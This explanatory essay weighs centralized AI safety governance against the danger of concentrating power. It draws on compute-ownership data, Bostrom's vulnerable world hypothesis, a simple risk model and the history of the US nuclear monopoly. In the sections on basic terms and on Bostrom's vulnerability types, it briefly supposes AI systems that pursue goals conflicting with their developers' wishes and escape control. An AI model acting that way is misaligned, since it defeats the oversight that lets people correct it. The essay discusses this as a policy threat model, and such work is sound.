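# Centralized AI safety governance and the concentration of power

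## Two dangers and how to weigh them

Centralized AI safety governance means giving some authority control over who may build, train or release the most capable AI systems, in order to prevent catastrophes. Proposals range from a national licensing agency to a treaty that would ban certain systems everywhere. Supporters warn that catastrophes could follow if such systems spread without control, or if developers race to build them carelessly. Critics reply that the controls could give a few people lasting power over a technology that economies, armies and governments may come to depend on.

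*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two camps in the debate over these fears. One wants to tightly regulate access to the strongest models and keep the ability to build them from spreading. The other regards the safety talk as fearmongering, sincere or not, that helps leading companies shut out competitors, and it sees the resulting consolidation of power as the greatest danger. Asawa and Gonzalez think both concerns are legitimate. They do not accuse the companies of bad faith, but they would not take the companies' policy advice at face value, because the firms that know most about the risks also stand to profit from rules that keep others out.

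### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. This takes a great deal of computation, or "compute". People measure the compute used in one training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a compute threshold is a FLOP count above which some rule applies. They measure computing capacity in chips. The research institute Epoch AI converts chips of different makes into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. The conversion uses peak specifications, so real performance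 can differ.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, distinguishes between unrestricted weights, weights with conditions on use, and weights for research only. The common alternative is access through an API, where users send requests over the internet to a model that stays on machines the developer controls. A developer can cut off an API customer but cannot recall a downloaded copy of a model. Asawa and Gonzalez see no current way to enforce safeguards on open weights after a broad release.

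Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and of society, and nobody can correct them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the underlying fault "misalignment", meaning that the system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, although nobody intended harm. The distinction matters in practice because a rule that keeps dangerous models away from criminals does little about a model that its own developer cannot control.

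### Neither danger is a side issue

Concentration of power here means that a few people can decide matters that affect many, and the many can neither check nor remove them. Grey and Segerie list it among the systemic risks, which arise from the way AI enters economies and political systems rather than from one bad actor or one faulty model. They also distinguish catastrophes, which may strike a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential disasters, which do not allow recovery. They count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential disaster, along with human extinction. Political abuses and AI disasters might therefore both be permanent, so a comparison of the two should not assume that later generations could repair only the political abuses.

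The best available survey of expert opinion supports taking both dangers seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds. They rated dangerous AI capabilities and the centralization of power among the five most severe risks, along with competitive dynamics, the racing that leads developers to release unsafe systems. On average, they estimated a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities if existing practices continue. In a scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance stayed above 10 per cent for both dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

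These percentages summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey also set a far lower bar for "catastrophic" than Grey and Segerie did: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm such as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million. The survey is therefore little help in ranking the two dangers, but it makes a proposal that counts only one of them hard to defend.

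### In whose hands, and how far

Power over AI can gather in a firm, a group of firms, an executive agency, a state, a bloc of states or a world body, and the remedies differ in each case. Customers can leave a single firm for a rival, and courts and competition authorities can act against it. If several firms move together, customers can no longer escape by switching. An executive agency has powers that no firm has, such as searching premises and imposing fines, but a legislature can rewrite its mandate and judges can overrule it. A state that controls the whole technology is constrained by elections and a constitution if it is a democracy, and otherwise mostly by resistance from other states. People outside a bloc have no vote in it. Under a world body, people would have nowhere else to go and no rival system to compare it with.

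The formal holder of a power may not be the one who exercises it. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that nearly all the people with close knowledge of frontier models work for the companies that make them. An agency that has to rely on those companies' judgement may end up enforcing their preferences. This is one form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms.

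Proposals for AI safety can be put in a rough order by how much they centralize.

| Proposal | What it involves | What power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish or report what they build and how they test it | Officials and the public learn more; nobody can forbid anything |
| Audit | Outsiders examine a developer's models and safety measures | Auditors, and those who accredit them, gain access and influence |
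| Licence | A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | An agency can refuse |
| Chip control | Governments track AI chips or limit who may buy them | States along the supply chain can deny others the means, abroad as well as at home |
| Single project | Only one project may train the most capable models | Its directors and sponsors alone hold the strongest systems |
| Global ban | Nobody anywhere may build systems above a set level | Enforcers can inspect and stop anyone |

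Limits on open weights belong near the licence, since they forbid one way of releasing a model. Details can move a proposal up or down. An audit that a developer must pass before release is in effect a licence, and chip tracking that only records sales centralizes less than a strict licensing regime. The last two rows also differ in what they would concentrate. A single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as skilled humans at most cognitive work, would put the technology itself in one place. A ban would stop anyone from having the technology and concentrate only the power to enforce the ban.

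The lower half of the table now has practical as well as academic relevance. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued after the US elections of November 2026 that a severe enough incident would transform the politics of AI. He expects better-informed groups to rally then around the slogan "ban superintelligence". The case for going that far draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some technologies may be too destructive for a world without strong central control.

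### The baseline is already concentrated

A proposal should be compared with what would probably happen without it. Frontier AI development is already concentrated in a few firms in very few countries, though critics of licensing sometimes write as if a regulator would be centralizing a field of many independent developers.

Stanford HAI counts the notable AI models of 2025 from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea five. OpenAI released the most (19), followed by Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11). "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so even fewer organizations probably work at the frontier than these counts suggest. Public knowledge of how the models are built is also limited, because developers withheld the training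 code of 80 out of 95 notable models.

Frontier developers also command enormous computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
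| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this computing power from cloud companies, so they depend on a second group of firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In the wider market for cloud infrastructure, where businesses rent computing of every kind, Amazon had 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

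Hardware further limits the number of contenders. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of AI compute, and Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It puts the total computing power of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

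Capability spreads more easily than hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by only about four months since January 2026 on a composite index. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the top American model led its best Chinese competitor by just 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The frontier developers also do not use most of the world's AI compute. The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total of 17.1 million given in the *AI Index Report*, though the two estimates may be for slightly different dates. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

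The baseline is thus a forecast, and people who disagree about a proposal often disagree about the forecast first. Someone who expects open models to stay four months behind will think a licensing regime destroys real competition, while someone who expects three companies to pull away will see it as the only public control over them. Market shares do change. TelecomTV reports that SpaceX launched its cloud business in 2026 and already has about 3 per cent of the market. A licence designed around today's leaders could prevent such changes, which would be a harm even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

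Supporters of control can abuse the baseline rule. Existing private concentration does not make a new public power harmless. A cloud company can turn a customer away, but a government can also search the customer's offices or make it a crime to buy elsewhere. A new control may check the firms' power, replace it or add to it, and the last case is the worst. However, governments can exercise power over AI companies even without new legislation. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. Compared with improvised orders like that, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might even narrow what officials can do.

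### Five questions for every instrument

The same five questions apply to each proposal, from a reporting duty to a world ban.

1. *Does it work against the stated danger?* The danger needs a name first, because an instrument can be effective against one threat and useless against another. Chip controls hinder a group that needs a huge training run. They do not touch a criminal who downloads a finished model and runs it on modest hardware.

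2. *Who gains what power?* A good answer identifies the holder and the act: to see, to delay, to refuse, to shut down. It includes those who gain without any formal role, such as large firms that can afford the cost of compliance when their smaller rivals cannot.

3. *Can the holder turn that power to other uses?* The usual name for this is mission creep, the use of a power for purposes other than the one it was granted for. Inspectors who may enter a data centre to look for a forbidden training run might also learn what else its customers do there. How much they could learn depends on the design, so a promise of good behaviour is a poor answer to this question.

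4. *Who can check or withdraw it?* Courts, legislatures, member states and expiry dates can all serve, provided that those who do the checking have the information and the time. A legal right to dissolve a body is worth less once that body alone controls the strongest AI systems, or once nobody else knows how to do its work.

5. *Would a less concentrating measure do as well?* This means trying the rows higher up the table before settling on a lower one, and asking how much safety the milder measure would give up. If audits would catch nearly everything that a licence would, the licence has to justify itself by the remainder. If a single undetected violation could be fatal, even a small remainder may be enough.

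The fifth question takes time to answer, and there may not be much time. According to 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans already want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. Wiblin expects the decisive bargaining to happen in the days and weeks after a disaster, when the public is angry and many legislators are new to the subject. A milder measure then stands a chance only if somebody has already drafted it.

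## When a dangerous technology might need central control

The case for central control is strongest where a single violation could be fatal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would follow if some technologies were that dangerous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

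His main example changes the history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would not have been able to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, idle students would have worked out the reason. Officials could have confiscated glass and batteries, but they would probably have had the political will to do so only after several cities had been destroyed.

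### The hypothesis and its four kinds of danger

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and states also have such varied motives that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

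Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

| Vulnerability | What makes disaster likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Destruction is so easy that the few who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes": a bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed |
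| Type 2b | Very many actors gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated users go ahead | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

AI could fit several rows. A model that let a lone user design a pandemic pathogen would resemble easy nukes. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. An AI system that escaped control even though its developers had cooperated and taken ordinary care would be closer to the strangelets. Central control could end a race, but it would do much less about a hidden flaw, because a sole developer who misjudged the danger would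 also go ahead, though a cautious one would have time to check.

### Policing, world governance and the panopticon

Bostrom looks at four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds two of them weak. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, in his view, although he favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little if destruction were easy. He suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would choose to devastate civilization, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the original total and half of it.

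That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means that a state can intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Global governance means that some institution can hold states to an agreement even when they have strong reasons to break it. Policing is the main need if individuals can easily make nuclear weapons, while governance matters more if states can safely strike first. A pathogen that could kill billions after one release would call for both, because any state that didn't monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Better domestic surveillance might even make wars between states worse, since governments with more control over their populations can tax and conscript them more effectively.

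Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Citizens may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. Bostrom calculates that if the yearly cost fell to about US$140 a person, monitoring the world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

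He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority stamp out unpopular ways of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a regime with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says even a system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, but admits that more study is needed to know how well this would work in practice. He does not say whether the protection is worth the danger.

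His argument supports only powers over acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and over disputes between states that could end in devastation. But the hypothesis sets no condition on who holds these powers. In theory, the holder could be one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency.

### Counting the holders

Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take an action independently, the probability that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose N holders of a technology each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The following figures assume that p is 0.1 per cent, a number chosen purely for illustration.

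| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Suppose that a central controller takes over, and let q be the yearly probability that it abuses its position. If control eliminates the original danger, and abuse would be just as bad as the catastrophe, control is worthwhile when q is smaller than P. The break-even value of q is 1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with a thousand.

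Those two conditions favour control. Let e be the share of the danger that control removes, C the harm from a catastrophe, and A the harm from abuse. The expected yearly harm is P × C without control and about (1 − e) × P × C + q × A with it. Control does better only if q < e × P × (C ÷ A). If control removes half the danger and abuse would be twice as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even value of q falls by three-quarters, to 0.25 per cent with ten holders and about 16 per cent with a thousand. A controller that keeps the technology is still a holder, so with ten holders at the start, e cannot exceed about 0.9.

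Assuming independence can produce badly wrong estimates. If a thousand users run copies of one model and the danger is a flaw in that model, they may all fail together or not at all. In the extreme case, the total yearly risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 63 per cent, the same risk a central controller running that model would face. People also imitate each other, so p may rise for everyone else after one spectacular attack, and the simple formula would then underestimate the following year's risk.

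The assumption of equal probabilities is just as doubtful. If ten of the thousand holders have a 10 per cent chance each and the other 990 have 0.001 per cent each, the combined chance is about 65 per cent, much as before, but excluding the ten would bring it down to 1 per cent. Screening would then achieve nearly as much as a monopoly could, provided that somebody can identify the ten. Bostrom recommends something similar for the early years of a dangerous biotechnology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and employers can vet them.

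For AI, the result depends heavily on the assumed number of holders. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, so at a p of 0.1 per cent their combined risk would be 1 per cent a year or less. If a dangerous capability reaches open-weight models a few months later, there may be thousands or millions of holders, though p would surely be far lower for an average user than for a developer that runs huge experiments.

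### Whether defence can keep up

The calculation also leaves out the offence-defence balance, which is how difficult it is to cause harm compared with preventing it. If defences stop a share d of all attempts, the effective probability for each holder falls to p × (1 − d). Wide access is therefore tolerable only where defences are very good. With a thousand holders, defences would have to stop about 99 per cent of attempts to reduce the yearly risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. With ten holders, stopping 90 per cent would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent.

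Pessimists on AI safety forums doubt that defenses can be good enough. They argue that defenders have to protect every target because an attacker can pick the least protected one. Building more missiles is cheaper than intercepting them, and someone who can start one epidemic can start two at once to overwhelm the response. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing wastewater might largely solve the problem of ordinary pathogens but still leave a society open to some other weapon that advanced AI makes cheap to build.

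The history of nuclear strategy is a reason for caution about such general claims. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis. Strategists then came to believe that missile submarines made it practically impossible to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in one attack, and the temptation to strike first declined. Bostrom uses this case to show how a less fortunate technology could have made the Cold War deadlier, but it equally shows that an invention can stabilize a dangerous situation. He also describes vulnerabilities that "close" once protection becomes affordable. An assessor therefore needs to judge each weapon separately, including how long its countermeasures would take, because the failure of interceptors against missiles is little evidence about whether air filters can stop viruses.

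### The controller as a catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan treats totalitarian rule as a global catastrophe in its own right. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) counts over 100 million civilians killed by brutal twentieth-century governments. Caplan argues that rulers needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to remake human behaviour. This counts against the optimistic view, held by some advocates of control, that a secure ruler with AI-generated wealth could make everyone comfortable at trivial cost and so probably would. Bostrom remarks that a ruler with an AI police force would have less need to kill, but on Caplan's account need was never the main motive.

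Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), a website on economics, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system, and that Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies within thirteen years. To last, a regime must produce loyal successors, but as long as freer countries exist, it must also expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would remove that difficulty, so he considers movement towards one the great political danger. In a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify such a government,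 though he adds that anyone who loses sleep over his chapter takes him too seriously.

q is the probability of abuse once a central authority exists, so Caplan's 5 per cent cannot stand in for it. His figure is an average over all the futures he can imagine, including those in which nobody ever sets up such an authority. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it comes to about 0.005 per cent a year, which would make almost any central control look worthwhile. Ilya Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent. Even 50 per cent over one century works out at only 0.7 per cent a year. That is below the 1 per cent for ten holders if control works perfectly and abuse is no worse than the catastrophe, but well above the 0.25 per cent under the harsher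 assumptions. A guess about q is therefore of little use without an estimate of how well the control works.

There are reasons to put q lower for most AI proposals. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which it describes as a series of unlikely steps. A licensing agency in one democracy is far from doing either, but a body that alone held the strongest AI systems might already be much of the way there.

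In a direct reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random. He argues that engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance and avoid drawing the black balls. Bostrom partly anticipates this when he lets the balls have textures that hint at their colour. He also observes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and a good map of the worst technologies would also help people who want to misuse them.

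Ćirković's other objection is more serious. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards have killed her father. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. If he is right, though, p depends on how the controller behaves. For example, if a regime stops half of all attempts but also doubles the number of attempts, just as many go unstopped as before.

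### The argument for acting early

Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until a vulnerability is obvious. A surveillance system takes years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. International agreements can take decades. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them but achieved only limited disarmament. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* holds that the world can solve its problems without a world government, and Bostrom concedes one good example, the Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed ozone depletion.

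Some forum writers add an argument specific to AI. The cost of training a model of given ability falls as algorithms improve, so many more people will later be able to build a system that only a few organizations can build today. For example, if a dangerous system costs a billion dollars now and the cost halves every year, it will cost about a million in ten years. Inspectors who could once have watched a few dozen large data centres would then have to watch every firm, and many individuals, with a million dollars to spend. On this view, delaying control out of concern for liberty will lead to control that is more invasive and less effective.

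The argument is sound if the danger stays the same while the cost falls. It weakens if defences improve during those ten years, or if the feared capability turns out to be less dangerous than it looked. Early control also adds risk, since at a q of 0.5 per cent a year, ten extra years of central power add nearly 5 percentage points to the chance of abuse. Officials would be creating that power when they know least about the danger, and Caplan argues that few of the last century's problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. Narrower steps can gain time, and Bostrom lists several for biology, such as tracking key equipment, checking customers and vetting laboratory staff.

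### What an assessor must show

Anyone who claims that an AI danger needs central control should explain how the disaster would happen in enough detail for others to test the explanation. Someone who argues that open models will let anyone start a pandemic, for example, needs evidence about the materials and laboratory skill required as well as the instructions. They should also estimate how many people could complete every step now and in a few years, and how many of those people might want to.

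In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, ordinary policy fails because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. If a real attack needs a scarce ingredient or a rare machine, governments can guard that instead of restricting AI models. To justify central control, an assessor has to explain why guarding it, together with the defences people could realistically build in time, would still leave an unacceptable risk. Civilization's safety from Type 1 dangers may also depend on the least cooperative country, so a national controller's plan must deal with what people do abroad.

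An assessor should estimate the risk of abuse over the same period as the risk of catastrophe, and for the specific body under discussion, taking into account the courts that oversee it, its expiry date and its access to the technology. These estimates won't be precise, but the assessor can give a range for each and report whether the case for central control holds at both ends.

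## What state monopoly over nuclear technology achieved and cost

Nuclear technology is the most complete precedent for putting a dangerous technology under central control. In 1946 the United States made it a state monopoly at home and proposed an international monopoly at the United Nations. The domestic monopoly lasted for years and loosened in stages. The international one was never created, and a much weaker system of treaties and inspections developed instead.

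### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Private owners lost their title and received compensation. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, with frequent inspections, and anyone who transferred more than trivial amounts of mined uranium needed a licence.

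The Act also defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using such material to generate power, except what the Commission cleared for publication. On a strict reading, a scientist with no government ties who works out a bomb design has produced a state secret, even if no official has ever seen it. Physics World quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein as saying that the statute allowed this "born secret" interpretation. Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) says that the clause went through several awkward drafts because the drafters wanted the Commission to enforce secrecy without making knowledge inherently secret. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

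The original bill, from December 1945, was much more open. In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and by April an alarmed Senate committee had added the secrecy clause, which is still in force. Wellerstein writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the war, leaked the story to damage the opponents of secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the source may instead have been in the FBI or the Justice Department.

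Congress did put checks on the Atomic Energy Commission. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners, and the Commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", a duty it acknowledged in its first report (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). The Commission also had to refuse or restrict licences that might foster a private monopoly. But the same body was responsible for encouraging research, making the bombs, licensing users and deciding what the public could know.

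### The plan for an international monopoly

In March 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out the proposal, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson's committee, which had appointed the board, agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national programmes offered little hope of security. International ownership would also make violations easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner claimed to be doing.

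*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving an international authority control of raw materials, production plants and research on explosives. States would keep other research and safe power reactors, under licences and inspection. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The report assumed that fuel could be "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is not technically possible.

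President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch's revised version, presented in June 1946, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and gave much of the mining and refining back to private industry. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could go on making bombs until a later stage. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and let each state punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

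Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have defeated the plan. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and by mid-1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even willing negotiators would have faced a harder problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets for American bombers. The two sides also could not agree on who should give up an advantage first.

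Opinions differ on how much Baruch's changes mattered. Oppenheimer thought they wrecked the plan. Wellerstein considers many of them astute, because later arms control raised the same questions about inspections and punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight over the veto was pointless, since the other states could have gone to war with a violator whatever the voting rules were.

The American monopoly also made preventive war tempting. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the country accepted the Baruch Plan. The public was tired of war, the American arsenal was small, and intelligence about targets was poor, all of which counted against the idea.

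### What secrecy cost

Secrecy gave Groves an advantage in every argument because he could tell opponents they didn't know the facts. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he convinced Truman the American monopoly would last a long time. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled the debate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy also misled the military. In January 1946, planners drew up an attack that required 196 bombs, including reserves, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

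The monopoly also harmed people outside the government. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, apparently telling almost none of them what it was. The injections began under the Manhattan Project, and the Commission kept them secret. In 1995, a presidential advisory committee counted about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small tracer doses unlikely to cause harm. The committee also found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, which is an example of mission creep.

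The Commission began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951 and assured people downwind that they were safe. A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that officials had disregarded and suppressed evidence of harm to sheep and people. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers in the United States. Some of these cases would have occurred even without secrecy, but secrecy kept families from taking simple precautions, such as not giving children fresh milk after a test.

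The Commission could also end a scientist's career in American weapons research, because the field had no other employer. In June 1954 it voted four to one against restoring the security clearance of Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers could not see many of the documents the other side used. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

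In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that Morland had neither a clearance nor access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case, but by then its attempt to suppress the article may have confirmed that Morland was right. Any control on ideas has this weakness, because enforcing it draws attention to the idea and helps outsiders judge whether it is correct.

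The most consequential concentration of power is over the use of the weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, notes that people often cite the Act as the only statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it has no provision on their use. The Act lets the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman had already reserved the decision to use them to himself in August 1945, and the practice became permanent. It began as civilian control over generals and now allows one person to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

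### Why Congress split the Commission

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and run power reactors under licence. The Commission now had to both promote the new industry and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics accused it of being lax about reactor safety, radiation limits and the choice of sites to avoid slowing the industry. Congress abolished the Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and weapons production went to a separate energy agency.

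The conflict of interest had lasted twenty years, even though a congressional committee had a legal right to be informed throughout. One likely reason is that the committee also wanted nuclear power to succeed. Keeping a legislature informed may not correct a regulator's bias if the legislators share it.

### Fewer nuclear states than expected

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were six, including Israel, which had almost certainly built weapons in secret, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The existing powers did not limit their own arsenals, which grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

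The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has far less power than Baruch's authority would have had. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if a state diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency can report violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

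This system works best on material that states declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, an NPT member they had been visiting for years. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that helps it search for undeclared activities, but states can refuse to sign it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium figures in 1992. The government refused them further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

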